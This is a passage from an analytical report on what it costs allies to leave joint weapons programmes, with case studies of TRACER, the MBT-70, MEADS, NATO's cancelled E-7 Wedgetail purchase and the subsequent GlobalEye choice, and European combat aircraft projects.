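Britain spent about £92 million of its £131 million, or 70 percent, after February 2000, when the American intention to leave was already known. Some of this would have been hard to avoid, since a partner that withdrew early owed termination costs. The money also paid for two working demonstrators. In November 2001, a month after the governments announced the cancellation, Lockheed Martin's *SIKA International Rolls Out TRACER/FSCS Chassis* (2001) presented one team's chassis as the first of several steps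 towards a complete vehicle. Both teams demonstrated their vehicles in the summer of 2002, but no army ordered either.

### The technology saved for later

Both governments said that other programmes would use the work. The US Army called FSCS a "technology carrier" for FCS and promised in its *Army RDT&E Budget Item Justification (R-2 Exhibit)* (2002) to pass on what it had learned about fitting the equipment into a vehicle that a C-130 could carry. According to Hansard, Moonie told Parliament that TRACER had produced "a pool of key technologies" for programmes such as FRES. In the terms used for joint programmes, this was a joint termination accompanied by a redirection.

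Some technology moved to FCS. In June 2003 the Pentagon gave one of the teams $4.75 million to develop TRACER's sensor equipment further, about 3 percent of what the United States had owed on the two demonstration contracts. The Army had promised the much larger FCS programme $454 million for fiscal years 2002 to 2005, for its share of early work with the Pentagon's research agency, and FCS went on to cost billions.

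Technology from the scout vehicle had been passed to the Future Combat System's manned vehicles. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates recommended cancelling these vehicles, a family of eight tracked types, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) “Spin-Outs” and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)*. The Army started again with a Ground Combat Vehicle, which the Pentagon ended in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV) Program* (2014).

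FRES was a £14 billion plan for up to 3,700 vehicles, of as many as 16 types, that could be carried by air. The British ministry had concluded from operations in Kosovo and Sierra Leone that such vehicles should weigh no more than 17 to 25 tonnes. The ministry left another joint project, a 33-tonne troop carrier developed with Germany and the Netherlands, because it was too heavy. Britain had spent £57 million on that project.

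A vehicle light enough for a C-130 could not carry enough conventional armour to protect its crew, so the ministry relied on advanced materials, sensors and defensive systems to make up the difference. Its trials showed that these were not ready. By early 2006 it had raised the weight limit to between 25 and 30 tonnes and accepted that the vehicles would need a larger aircraft, the A400M. In 2008 it relaxed the limit again, which allowed the troop carrier it had rejected six years earlier to compete for the FRES order. The ministry suspended that part of FRES in December 2008, after spending £133 million.

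The reconnaissance part of FRES survived and became the vehicle now called Ajax. Think Defence's *Ajax* names TRACER as one of its influences. When the NAO reported in 2011, the ministry had spent £142 million on this part, expected to spend another £7.6 billion, and did not plan to have the vehicles in service before 2017. They were to have a 32-tonne hull that could grow to 42 tonnes, well above the weight limit Britain had once thought essential for rapid deployment.

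TRACER's most advanced ideas, including hybrid electric drive for nearly silent movement and quiet rubber tracks, were slow to enter service. The NAO observed that many of them were still not in service on an armoured vehicle 14 years after the two countries agreed their requirement, and that the 40mm gun was only then mature enough to fit. In a comment on Think Defence's history of TRACER, Alan Gray, who describes himself as a former government scientist who worked on its sensors, says that Ajax's managers ignored many of the project's lessons. One comment is limited evidence, but it illustrates a real problem with plans to save technology. A government can store a demonstrator and its test reports, but the engineers who understand them move to other work, and the next programme's managers have their own requirements.

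### An earlier attempt: the MBT-70

The United States had been through something similar with West Germany after the two governments agreed in 1963 to develop a tank together, the MBT-70, and share control of the project. McNaugher (1981), in the RAND study *Collaborative Development of Main Battle Tanks*, traces its failure to requirements that the armies could not reconcile. The Americans wanted a weapon that fired their Shillelagh anti-tank missile, while the Germans preferred a conventional gun. The partners tried to satisfy both with a launcher that could fire both missiles and shells, which proved slow, difficult and expensive to develop. Each country then began developing its own versions of major parts, including the gun, engine and suspension, so the partners paid for much of the work twice.

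The cost of 14 pilot vehicles rose to more than $303 million, according to Carlin's *MBT-70*. West Germany cut back its participation in 1969, and the United States ended the joint work early in 1970. The Americans tried a simpler version, the XM-803, but Congress cancelled it when the Army put its price at $850,000 to $1 million per tank. They then developed the XM-1, which became the M1 Abrams. The Germans had completed their Leopard 2 by 1974, according to GAO's *Department of Defense Consideration of West Germany's Leopard* (1977). McNaugher could not identify any money or time that the collaboration had saved and thought it more plausible that it had used more of both.

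The scout vehicle's partners handled their requirements better, relaxing them within about two months of the Pentagon's complaint. But the tank partners gained more from their failed project. Both later fielded a national tank, and in 1978 the US Army chose a German 120mm gun for later versions of the XM-1. The Germans had begun developing it during the MBT-70 programme because they doubted that the missile launcher would succeed. When the joint tank ended, the gun already had an army that wanted it and a national programme to fund it, although the work had looked like wasteful duplication at the time.

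## The air defence system that cost as much to leave as to continue

The Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) was a set of mobile radars, launchers and command posts for shooting down aircraft, cruise missiles and short-range ballistic missiles. The United States, Germany and Italy developed it together to replace the Patriot system in the United States and Germany and Nike Hercules in Italy. In February 2011 the United States announced that it would not buy MEADS. It kept paying for development until the money it had promised ran out, because its officials expected leaving at once to cost about as much.

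MEADS, like the scout vehicle, was meant to get forces to a war quickly. GAO reported in 1998 that moving a Patriot battalion would take 77 flights by the C-5, a very large transport aircraft, while moving a MEADS battalion would take 36. A C-130, which was too small for Patriot, could then carry MEADS around the war zone. The designers also wanted MEADS to cover every direction at once and keep up with troops driving cross-country, neither of which Patriot could do.

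The US Army had another reason to look for partners, because the Pentagon would not approve development without a draft agreement with allies. The United States invited Germany in 1994. Germany wanted a wider European project, so France and Italy joined. France left over budget problems before the others signed the first memorandum in May 1996. It covered only a $108 million phase to define the system. The United States paid 60 percent, Germany 25 percent and Italy 15 percent, and any of them could leave when the next phase began.

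Officials in all three countries told GAO that they could afford MEADS only if they acquired it jointly. The Pentagon's missile defence office expected to need $1.8 billion for the American half of development and another $10.1 billion for equipment, but it had budgeted nothing for MEADS after fiscal year 1999. Some American and European officials warned the auditors that allies might come to see the United States as an "unreliable partner".

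### A fixed ceiling and a moving date

The United States and Italy signed the memorandum for full development in September 2004, and Germany approved it in April 2005, according to Lockheed Martin's *Germany Approves Nine Year MEADS Design and Development Program* (2005). The partners set a cost ceiling of $4 billion in 2004 prices. The United States took on 58 percent, Germany 25 percent and Italy 17 percent, according to the trade newspaper SpaceNews. The American share was about $2.3 billion.

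The partners soon wanted changes. Their first list would have raised the cost by $900 million, so they shortened it. Almost half of the remaining increase came from a decision to build a different command post for each country instead of a common one, according to FlightGlobal's *Programme adds expanded requirements from German, Italian and US governments*.

In the mid-1990s planners expected production to begin in 2007, but the 2004 plan moved the date to 2014. In November 2010 the NATO agency that managed MEADS proposed extending development by at least 30 months, which would have delayed production until at least 2018. Ahern (2011), a Pentagon acquisition official, told Congress in *Ballistic Missile Defense Program Progress* that American units would then have received the system around 2020.

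### Three options in February 2011

The memorandum required the partners to review the programme once the design was essentially complete, which happened in August 2010. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Medium Extended Air Defense System (MEADS) Fact Sheet* (2011), the Pentagon considered three options during the review: terminate the programme at once, continue only until the money under the ceiling ran out, or ask its partners to amend the memorandum and add the time and money needed to finish.

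The United States chose to continue up to the spending ceiling and then stop. The remaining money would pay for a "proof of concept", in which the companies would complete prototypes, demonstrate the main components, connect some of them and document the results by 2014. Germany and Italy could then go into production if they wished, and the United States could return if its plans changed. Lockheed Martin, the lead American company, said openly that it hoped to persuade the United States to return.

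Money was the main reason for not going further. The Army would have had to pay for both MEADS and upgrades to Patriot over the same two decades, partly because MEADS was so late that Patriot had to stay in service longer. Pentagon officials also thought existing systems could supply some of what MEADS was meant to provide, including all-round coverage, and doubted the programme's managers had overcome their early problems. They admitted a programme with this record "might ordinarily" be a candidate for cancellation.

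To avoid termination liability, they did not cancel the programme. The Pentagon's chief budget official, Robert Hale, said for the same reason that the department would let it "run out", according to Defense Daily's *DoD To Let MEADS Program ‘Run Out,’ Budget Official Says*. On 6 April 2011 the three countries' armaments directors approved a plan to end development within two years, the newsletter publisher Inside Defense reported. By then, only the United States had ruled out buying the system.

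### The exit rule

Army Secretary John McHugh told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 31 March 2011 that, under terms the three governments had agreed a few years earlier, a country withdrawing before the proof of concept would owe everything it would have paid up to that point. He did not know the exact cost of leaving but put it "somewhere north of $800 million", according to the reporter Emelie Rutherford. Senator John McCain said that neither he nor taxpayers understood why ending a programme should cost as much as continuing it. McHugh could not say precisely who had negotiated the terms for the United States, and the committee's chairman, Carl Levin, promised to have his staff find out.

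McHugh was probably simplifying. The United States proposed the proof of concept in February 2011, so the 2004 memorandum is unlikely to have tied a deadline to it, and he may have meant the end of the funded phase. SpaceNews later reported that the memorandum required a departing partner to give 180 days' notice, keep paying its share until it left, and cover "all contract modification or termination costs" that its departure caused. Those terms are close to the usual ones for a joint programme. They lead to the result McHugh described only if cancelling the contracts costs nearly as much as completing them.

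The US liability also depended on whether Germany and Italy agreed to stop. Ahern told the House that the United States expected to owe termination costs "in the absence of a decision of all the MoU partner nations" to end the work. If both partners had agreed, the United States would have faced no claims from them, though the companies could still have demanded compensation.

### Staying and leaving compared

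By February 2011 the United States had spent about $1.5 billion on this phase of MEADS and had about $804 million left to pay under the ceiling. Finishing development would cost at least another $974 million, and certifying the system for American use and connecting it to other American defences would cost about $800 million more. The table adds up these figures, using McHugh's estimate for the cost of leaving.

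| Choice in February 2011 | Further American cost | Total, with the $1.5 billion already spent | What the further money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | $800 million or more | $2.3 billion or more | Release from the programme |
| Stop at the ceiling | About $804 million | About $2.3 billion | Prototypes, tests and technical data |
| Finish development | At least $1.78 billion | At least $3.28 billion | A completed design |
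| Finish, certify and integrate | At least $2.58 billion | At least $4.08 billion | A system ready for American use, before any purchases |

The Pentagon could not recover the $1.5 billion already spent, so only further costs mattered to the decision. If the exit had cost exactly $800 million, leaving at once would have saved about $4 million compared with staying to the ceiling. Rutherford reports that Ahern had also heard a figure of $846 million, which would have made leaving $42 million more expensive than staying. Either way, the United States would have given up the tests for little or no saving.

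By contrast, stopping at the ceiling saved at least $974 million compared with finishing development, and about $1.77 billion compared with preparing the system for American use. The Pentagon's cost analysts estimated that finishing development would cost $1.16 billion, which would make the saving larger.

The biggest saving came from not buying the system. In 2004 the Pentagon expected to spend $24.2 billion on procurement for Patriot and MEADS, which it managed as one programme. By the end of 2012, with no American purchase of MEADS planned, the estimate had fallen to $8.9 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report (SAR)* (2013). An exit charge of $800 million looks smaller beside those sums and would not have been a good reason to start production.

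The cost of leaving is the least reliable number in the comparison. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), said of defence cancellations in general that officials do not really know the termination costs "until they try to do it". The figure also changes as a phase goes on, because less work is left to cancel.

### Congress tries to stop paying

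Many legislators were unconvinced. Michael Turner, who chaired the House subcommittee on missile defence, said in April 2011 that spending $800 million on a system that would not enter production "simply makes no sense", and he urged the Pentagon to negotiate a cheaper ending. For fiscal year 2012 the administration asked for $406.6 million and Congress gave it $390 million. Congress also told the Pentagon to reach an agreement with Germany and Italy either to end the programme or to complete it within that sum, and withheld three-quarters of the money until it received a plan.

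German policymakers accepted the idea of a joint termination in October 2011, according to the Council for Citizens Against Government Waste's *CAGW Releases Report on Medium Extended Air Defense System*. The council, which campaigned against the spending, pointed out that if Italy also agreed, the United States would owe its partners nothing. But the partners did not end the programme together. In April 2012 the Pentagon told Congress that Germany and Italy had not agreed to restructure it and still expected an American contribution for 2013.

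In the same report, the Pentagon estimated that withdrawing would cost about $348 million, according to SpaceNews. It was asking Congress for $400.9 million to stay for the final year. Leaving would therefore have saved about $53 million, or 13 percent of the request, if Germany and Italy accepted the Pentagon's estimate of what it owed. This was more than the 2011 saving but still small, and the United States would have lost the last tests and the technical records.

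Congress seemed unlikely to approve the $400.9 million for MEADS, as the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had both voted to reject it. In a letter of 9 July, the German defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, warned Defense Secretary Leon Panetta of "unintended consequences" if the United States withdrew its funding, according to Defense Daily's *German Defense Minister Sees Consequences If MEADS Funding Lost*. His Italian counterpart wrote to Panetta and senior members of Congress that Italy would hold the United States financially accountable for any withdrawal, according to Defense Daily's *Italy Will Hold U.S. Financially Accountable For Any MEADS Withdrawal, Minister Says*.

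According to SpaceNews, the defence authorization act for 2013 nevertheless appeared to end American involvement. The question was still open, because an authorization act sets policy and recommends sums, but a separate appropriation provides the money. On 10 January 2013 Michael Hain, the chairman of the MEADS board, wrote that the partners had "conflicting interpretations" of the memorandum and might end up in a dispute.

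De Maizière and his Italian colleague, Giampaolo Di Paola, wrote jointly to Panetta on 29 January. They said that if the United States did not pay for 2013, they would treat this as a unilateral withdrawal and expect the Americans to meet the memorandum's exit terms in full (German and Italian defence ministries, 2013). They estimated the economic damage to their countries at more than $400 million and asked for the money by the end of March.

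That estimate included both termination liability, which the memorandum clearly required a departing partner to pay, and development work that the partners could no longer carry out without American money. It is less clear that the United States would have owed them for the development work. General Enzo Vecciarelli, an Italian member of the MEADS board, nevertheless told SpaceNews that the reimbursement would be at least $400 million, and if he was right, Congress would have saved nothing by refusing to pay.

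The ministers also appealed to the alliance. Canada had recently withdrawn from NATO's existing radar aircraft programme and from a surveillance drone project, and the ministers called the American position the second sign of unreliability in a year. Officials had warned GAO about almost exactly this problem fifteen years earlier. A few days after the letter, de Maizière told the Munich Security Conference that "among allies there must be no uncoordinated drawdown of capabilities."

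On 26 March 2013, five days before the deadline, President Barack Obama signed a budget measure that included $380.8 million for the final year of MEADS. The money would pay for archiving the designs and for another intercept test. MEADS had shot down a target drone the previous November, and the new test would also include a ballistic missile. The Pentagon planned to close the programme during fiscal year 2014.

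Over the two years of the dispute, the administration asked for $807.5 million and received $770.8 million. The hearings, conditions and votes reduced the American payment by less than 5 percent.

### What the three countries bought

The United States kept Patriot. In April 2012 the Pentagon described plans to spend more than $2 billion improving it, according to Inside Defense. The Army made more use of the interceptor, an improved Patriot missile called the PAC-3 MSE, than of any other part of the MEADS programme. The United States was developing the missile separately and could fire it from Patriot launchers, as it did in a successful test against a ballistic missile in December 2012. The missile therefore had a user whether or not MEADS continued, much like the German tank gun that outlasted the MBT-70.

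Al Defaiya's *MBDA, Lockheed Celebrate 10 Years of MEADS Cooperation* (2014) reported that the companies were still promoting MEADS as Germany's replacement for Patriot in May 2014. The German government selected a system based on MEADS in 2015 but dropped the project in 2021, after years of negotiation, without ordering it. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germany bought the German IRIS-T SLM for medium ranges, the Israeli Arrow 3 for long-range ballistic missiles, and more Patriots.

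Italy relied on SAMP/T, which it had developed with France, and later ordered a new version. Vecciarelli had hoped in 2013 that Italy and Germany could use the MEADS technology to define a common European system. Instead the two countries chose different systems, and none of the three partners ever put MEADS into service.

### Protection for partners, or money wasted?

A costly exit clause can serve as a commitment device, making it expensive for a government to change its mind so that others can rely on its promise. Germany and Italy had good reason to want one. If the partners were to split the remaining cost in their agreed proportions, the American share of $804 million implies a total of about $1.39 billion, with Germany and Italy paying about $580 million. If the United States had left without paying anything, they would have needed the whole $1.39 billion to finish the same work, more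 than twice what they had planned.

Smaller partners can cause the same problem for larger ones. In his F-35 testimony on openparliament.ca, Dan Ross also said the other countries had already included Canada's contribution in their development and tooling plans.

The clause seems to have worked during the development phase. Legislators who wanted to cut the programme faced a bill roughly as large as the cost of continuing, and they funded almost everything the administration requested. The clause was only part of the reason, because the Pentagon also wanted the technical results and McHugh saw "some value" in the goodwill of Germany and Italy. According to Inside Defense, Heritage Foundation analysts opposed the cut because it would undermine cooperation just as NATO had made missile defence a central task.

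Critics fairly questioned what the money bought. McHugh himself told the House in March 2011 that the Army was "not convinced" the proof of concept was viable, and he could not tell senators what technology it would provide. No country fielded the system. Congress later sought estimates of termination liability for major weapons contracts, citing MEADS among its reasons, according to legislative material reproduced by Wifcon, a government contracting website. The same material cites a 2008 GAO finding that completing programmes had cost more than terminating them. MEADS fits this finding if completion includes buying the system, but in 2011 the United States was choosing between paying to leave and paying about the same for tests.

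Under the clause, the three governments could still have ended the programme together at any time and divided the savings, which would have been the remaining cost less whatever they owed the companies. But any one of them could refuse. If the Germans were ready to stop in October 2011, Italy, which paid 17 percent, could by refusing keep the United States liable for its 58 percent. The Americans might have offered Italy money for its consent, but McCain and Turner would probably not have welcomed another payment. Exit clauses of this kind are therefore most likely to waste money when one partner still wants the system or sees an advantage in holding out.

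Exit clauses also protect less than partners may hope. Germany and Italy got the American money for development but lost the American order, and with it the lower unit costs of producing for three countries. No exit clause in a development memorandum would have secured that order. By the time the partners held their review, the United States had spent about 65 percent of its share. With shorter phases it could have left earlier and at lower cost, but Germany and Italy would have had to worry more often about whether it would pay for the next phase.

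## NATO's cancelled radar aircraft, 2023 to 2025: when the largest partner leaves

Germany and Italy could hold the United States to its payments for MEADS because all three had signed a memorandum that made leaving expensive. The allies who planned to replace NATO's radar aircraft could not do the same. When the United States left their group in July 2025, they had chosen an aircraft but not ordered it, and four months later they dropped the plan to buy it.

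An airborne early warning aircraft carries a large radar high enough to detect aircraft far beyond the horizon of a radar on the ground. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a radar on a 20-metre mast can detect an aircraft flying at 100 metres only within about 60 kilometres. For a radar at 9,000 metres, the horizon limits detection of the same aircraft to about 430 kilometres. The crew can also direct fighters from the aircraft.

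NATO has flown the Boeing E-3 Sentry from Geilenkirchen in Germany since 1982. It began with 18 aircraft and still has 14. The fleet is one of the few capabilities the alliance itself owns, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Cancels Plan to Buy E-7 Wedgetails*. In a June 2018 letter to parliament, the Dutch government said that the 16 countries in the programme intended to extend the aircraft's life to 2035 (Ministerie van Defensie, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Defensie*, 2018). The Dutch defence ministry expects the aircraft to be worn out by then and wants a quieter replacement.

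### Six aircraft and seven partners

In November 2023 NATO's procurement agency chose the Boeing E-7A Wedgetail, a converted 737 airliner. The agency planned to buy six and have them on duty by 2031. An alliance official called six the minimum NATO's commanders needed to manage an air battle from the first day of a war, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO allies cancel E-7A Wedgetail order, eye replacement, says Netherlands*.

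The agency asked manufacturers for information and prices and studied how five other countries had bought the E-7, but it held no competitive tender. TWZ's *E-7 Wedgetail Radar Jet Procurement Plans Axed By NATO* reports that the agency concluded no other known system could meet the essential requirements in time. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, said allies could pool their money to buy aircraft that would be too expensive for them individually.

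The US Air Force planned to buy 26 E-7s. The Aviationist's *NATO Shelves Plans to Buy E-7 Wedgetail* (2025) attributes NATO's choice of the E-7 largely to the benefits of flying the same type as the Americans. The allies also planned to buy theirs through Foreign Military Sales, under which the US government buys from the manufacturer and sells to the ally. The United States was therefore a member of the buying group, the seller and by far the largest customer.

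The better figure for the group's size is seven countries: Belgium, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and the United States. This fits Defense News (2025), which reported from the Dutch ministry's statement that six countries remained after the United States left. Defence Industry Europe's *Netherlands and other countries Withdraw from Boeing E-7 purchase* and Breaking Defense both give eight, including the United States.

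### Why the Americans left

In June 2025 the Pentagon dropped the E-7 from its budget request for fiscal year 2026, partly because of cost. An Air Force official said the price per aircraft had risen from $588 million to $724 million, according to Military Times' *House backs $1.55 billion to revive E-7 Wedgetail, spares Navy Hawkeye* (2026). Across 26 aircraft, that increase comes to about $3.5 billion. The Air Force's target date for beginning to operate the E-7 had also slipped from 2027 to 2032, according to 45eNord.ca's *Dans une tournure ironique des événements, la Maison Blanche veut attaquer* (2026).

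Pentagon officials also doubted that the E-7 would survive in combat, because it is a large airliner that reveals its position whenever its radar is on. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that much future surveillance would come from space, and he preferred to fund satellites and existing aircraft. Until the satellites were ready, the Air Force could use the E-2D Hawkeye, a smaller radar aircraft that the US Navy flies from carriers. One American official said the satellites could arrive sooner than the E-7, though The Defense Post gave the early 2030s as their arrival date.

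The allies could not simply adopt this reasoning. The United States planned to replace the E-7 with satellites, but TWZ questioned whether European members of NATO could afford a comparable system. They might have bought access to the American satellites, but these did not exist yet.

Many members of Congress disagreed with the Pentagon. In November 2025 they included nearly $200 million for E-7 prototypes in the bill that ended a federal government shutdown. Their defence legislation for fiscal year 2026 provided $1.1 billion and prohibited the Pentagon from terminating the programme, according to FlightGlobal's *US E-7 Wedgetail prototypes advance despite Pentagon opposition* (2026). In February 2026 Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said he would build the two prototypes already under contract. Congress had also asked for a plan for the next stage of development, but Meink said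 that delivering one "does not mean we're going to put it in the budget".

### From one withdrawal to a joint cancellation

The United States cancelled its own order first and unilaterally left the NATO group a month later. The other six countries then agreed to end the purchase together. On 13 November 2025 the Dutch ministry announced that they had done so because the "strategic and financial basis" for it had disappeared (translated by Jennings, 2025, in *NATO abandons E-7 acquisition as 'strategic and financial basis has disappeared'*).

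The financial part of that basis is easier to work out. The Americans planned to fly 26 E-7s, NATO six and Britain three, 35 in total. If all three needed a software upgrade costing $350 million and split the bill by number of aircraft, NATO would pay $60 million. Without the Americans, the bill would be split across nine aircraft, and NATO would pay about $233 million for the same upgrade. The real increase would have been smaller if Australia, South Korea and Turkey, which already flew versions of the E-7, had shared the work.

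Britain had already shown the financial risk of a small order. It signed a $1.98 billion contract for five E-7s, or $396 million each, then cut the order to three to save money. Breaking Defense puts the estimated cost of the British programme at $2.57 billion, or about $857 million per aircraft. The two figures probably do not cover exactly the same things, but cutting the order by two-fifths clearly saved much less than two-fifths of the cost.

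The partners would also have shared spare parts, training, repairs and new software for decades. A manufacturer has less reason to keep making parts for a fleet of nine than for a fleet of 35. According to The Aviationist, Britain had ordered its aircraft before the United States and NATO chose the type, and it expected their fleets to help sustain its own. Britain was not in the NATO group, so it had no vote on a decision that made its aircraft harder to support.

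Political cover is harder to measure. In 2023 a defence minister could justify NATO's purchase of an American aircraft without a competition by saying that the US Air Force was buying it too. By late 2025 the same minister would have had to explain why Europeans should pay for an aircraft that the American defence secretary considered too vulnerable for a modern war. Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, said the American departure showed the importance of "investing as much as possible in European industry".

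The six remaining allies could have waited to see whether the United States would buy the E-7 after all. Congress was moving money into the aircraft in the same week that they cancelled their purchase, and Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that they might reverse course if the Pentagon relented. But the money was for prototypes, and nobody had promised an American fleet. The allies had no say in the American budget, and they needed to replace the E-3s by 2035 either way.

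### What leaving cost each side

Published accounts of the cancellation give no figure for what NATO had spent on the E-7. The sum was probably small because the alliance had not placed a firm order. That also meant there were no aircraft contracts to cancel, so the six remaining partners avoided a dispute over exit payments like the one the MEADS partners had for two years.

They lost time instead. NATO chose its next aircraft in July 2026, 32 months after it had chosen the E-7. Whether this delays the replacement depends on Saab, the Swedish company NATO has now chosen. Under the 2023 plan, the new aircraft would have been on duty in 2031, four years before the last E-3s retired. Saab says it can still meet the 2031 date. Its chief executive, Micael Johansson, said in summer 2026 that deliveries could begin in 2030 if the two sides reached an agreement soon, according to ch-aviation. If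 Saab is late, NATO can keep flying E-3s until 2035, but they will need more maintenance every year. The Aviationist reports that the US Air Force's E-3s were fit for missions only 55.7 percent of the time in 2024, though NATO's fly fewer hours and stay closer to home.

Boeing lost an order for six aircraft, worth roughly $3.5 billion to $4.3 billion at the American prices of $588 million to $724 million each. The export price would have differed, and the estimate excludes the support contracts that would have followed.

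When the six dropped their plans, the United States also lost the chance to share the cost of future upgrades with them. This became clear only when the United States reversed its own decision.

### Eleven allies choose a Swedish aircraft

The procurement agency reopened the competition in early 2026, according to Army Recognition (2026). On 7 July, at the NATO summit in Ankara, a group of allies announced that they would jointly buy Saab's GlobalEye, a Swedish radar mounted on a Canadian business jet, and they want up to ten. NATO (2026) lists the group's members as Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania and Sweden.

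All six countries that remained after the American withdrawal are on that list. The largest partner's exit ended the E-7 purchase but did not break up the group, which gained five new members within eight months of the cancellation. The countries probably stayed together because they still needed to replace the E-3s, which were due to retire in 2035, and buying alone would have cost each of them more.

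The new plan is not yet secure. On the day of the announcement, Saab said it had no contract or order (D'Urso, 2026, *NATO Selects Saab GlobalEye to Replace E-3 AWACS Fleet*). NATO was still negotiating in September. A Swedish general told Janes (2026) that the countries also have to sign a memorandum of understanding on the force that will operate the aircraft. The six countries that lost the E-7 have therefore chosen an aircraft but not ordered it, much as they had when the Americans left.

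On 10 September the Netherlands also announced a letter of intent with Sweden for one GlobalEye of its own, according to Ministerie van Defensie's *Nederland tekent overeenkomst met Zweden voor aanschaf GlobalEye* (2026). Saab would deliver it in 2031, and Dutch crews could begin training on Swedish systems in 2028. Breaking Defense's *Netherlands to purchase its own GlobalEye aircraft, on top of NATO’s order* (2026) interprets this as a way to guarantee coverage for Dutch needs beyond what the pooled fleet provides. Sole ownership also protects an aircraft from another partner's withdrawal, though the owner pays for all of it.

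Other allies are also buying or considering the GlobalEye. France signed a contract for two in December 2025, and in September 2026 Canada agreed to a non-binding outline for talks on six. According to *Dutch GlobalEye deal leaves big questions unanswered* (Felstead, 2026), NATO members could end up with as many as 22, counting national fleets. If they do, the GlobalEye will have the large group of allied users that the E-7 was supposed to have, and no single country will own most of the aircraft.

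The turn away from American suppliers is only partial. American companies contribute to the GlobalEye, and at the same summit some allies agreed to buy up to five Triton surveillance drones from the American company Northrop Grumman, as Breaking Defense reported.

### The Americans change their minds

In March 2026 an Iranian attack on an air base in Saudi Arabia destroyed a US Air Force E-3. The loss hastened a change of policy, according to a Ukrainian news report, Інше ТВ's *Пентагон шукає гроші на заміну літаків дальнього радіолокаційного виявлення* (2026). That month the Air Force added five E-7s to its Boeing contract, for a total of seven. *Pentagon confirms it will continue with the acquisition of E-7 Wedgetails* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) reports that Hegseth told the House Appropriations Committee in May that the Pentagon would fund the programme after all.

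On 17 June the White House asked Congress to move $1.55 billion into E-7 development for fiscal year 2027. Of this, $651 million would come from the Navy's purchases of the Hawkeye, the aircraft the Pentagon had wanted a year earlier to use in place of the E-7. The House committee supported the money for the E-7 but restored the Navy's Hawkeye purchases.

All seven American E-7s on contract are development aircraft. The House committee told the Air Force to explain, with its 2028 budget request, how many E-7s it needs and when it would produce them. The Senate's appropriators proposed another $2 billion for tracking aircraft from space in their bill for fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The E-7 program has survived, but the United States still has not committed to a fleet of 26 or any other size.

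Hegseth reversed course six months after the allies cancelled. A large country can leave a joint purchase and later decide it wants the product after all, but its partners may have made other plans by then.

### Did the allies choose better the second time?

Some evidence suggests that the American withdrawal helped the other allies. Saab had complained that the 2023 process was "rushed" and that NATO had decided before receiving the GlobalEye offer, according to Defense News' *NATO eyes Swedish-Canadian jet for AWACS role in shift away from Boeing* (2026). The second time, the agency invited competition. Sweden had since joined the alliance, so the allies could now buy from a European member. They may also get ten aircraft instead of the planned six, which would let them watch more places at once and cope better with the loss of one.

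The GlobalEye's supporters also say that it costs less to run, flies higher and can track targets on land and at sea as well as in the air. Its purchase price is a weaker argument. Defense News reported a price of about €550 million, or $643 million, per aircraft, which is 11 percent below the latest American price for the E-7 but above the earlier one. Ten GlobalEyes would therefore cost more than six E-7s at either American price. Saab sold two GlobalEyes to a Middle Eastern country in the summer of 2026 for about $1 billion, so that customer may have paid less per aircraft.

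The E-7 probably has the better radar. The Aviationist says that the E-7's antenna is larger and that many observers doubt Saab's radar can match its performance. Saab's radar can track targets on either side of the aircraft but reportedly can detect but not track those directly ahead or behind, so a crew may have to fly in circles to keep track of everything. The GlobalEye is also crewed, so it does not address the Pentagon's fear that an enemy would shoot down a crewed radar aircraft.

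In 2023 NATO found that only the E-7 could meet its essential requirements in time. Less than three years later, its members picked a rival that had already been on offer in 2023. Either the first assessment was too narrow or the allies have since accepted a less capable radar in return for more aircraft and a supplier they trust more. The Dutch statement's emphasis on European industry suggests that trust played a large part.

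The allies could reconsider mainly because of when the United States withdrew. They had not yet ordered any aircraft, the E-3s had ten years of service left, and Saab already had a substitute in production. If the United States had withdrawn in 2030, with six half-built E-7s on order, the other allies would have had to choose between paying much more for a small fleet and starting again with only five years left before the E-3s retired.

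## Europe's combat aircraft, 2012 to 2026: the fighter dropped, the software kept

The United States was by far the largest customer in NATO's radar aircraft purchase, so it could end the purchase by leaving. France, Germany and Spain, by contrast, planned to share a new fighter equally, but the French and German leaders dropped it in June 2026 because their companies could not agree on who would control the design. The leaders said they would keep the "combat cloud", the software and data links meant to connect the fighter with drones and other aircraft. Some of the programme's AI was meant for that software, so dropping the fighter did not end the AI work.

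France had already lost Britain as a partner. Their earlier project is the closest early case of allies stopping joint work on an uncrewed combat aircraft.

### The British-French drone

Britain and France signed two defence treaties at Lancaster House in London in November 2010. They dropped a plan for a long-endurance drone, then turned to an unmanned combat aircraft. After initial studies in 2012, they agreed in July 2014 on a £120 million feasibility phase with six companies, according to the British government's *UK and France strengthen defence co-operation* (2014). Britain had already developed an unmanned test aircraft called Taranis, and the French company Dassault Aviation led a European one called Neuron, as the aviation news service AIN (2016) reported.

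In March 2016, at a summit in Amiens, Britain and France announced a £1.54 billion project to build a prototype. AIN put each country's contribution at £750 million. Full-scale development would start in 2017, according to the British government's *Defence Secretary secures progress on Brimstone sales* (2016). That December the two governments signed an agreement to prepare for the next phase, which would start in late 2017, according to the British announcement, *UK Strengthens Defence Partnership With France* (2016). In that phase, the companies would build two full-size demonstrators by 2025. The armed forces would test them for five to ten years and might base an operational aircraft on them after 2030.

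Instead, Britain announced in December 2017 that it was withdrawing. Two members of the French parliament, Jacques Marilossian and Charles de la Verpillière, attributed the decision to cost when they presented the Assemblée nationale's *Bilan des accords de Lancaster House* (2020), a review of the treaties' first ten years. Britain was still producing the Typhoon, its version of the Eurofighter, and buying the F-35 from the United States. It then started a national fighter programme, Tempest, which later became part of GCAP with Italy and Japan.

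The deputies give a French account, and the order of events makes it less clear whether Britain or France abandoned the partnership. President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel had announced a joint French-German fighter in July 2017, five months before Britain withdrew. France therefore already had another partner for the larger aircraft it wanted by the time Britain weighed the cost of the drone.

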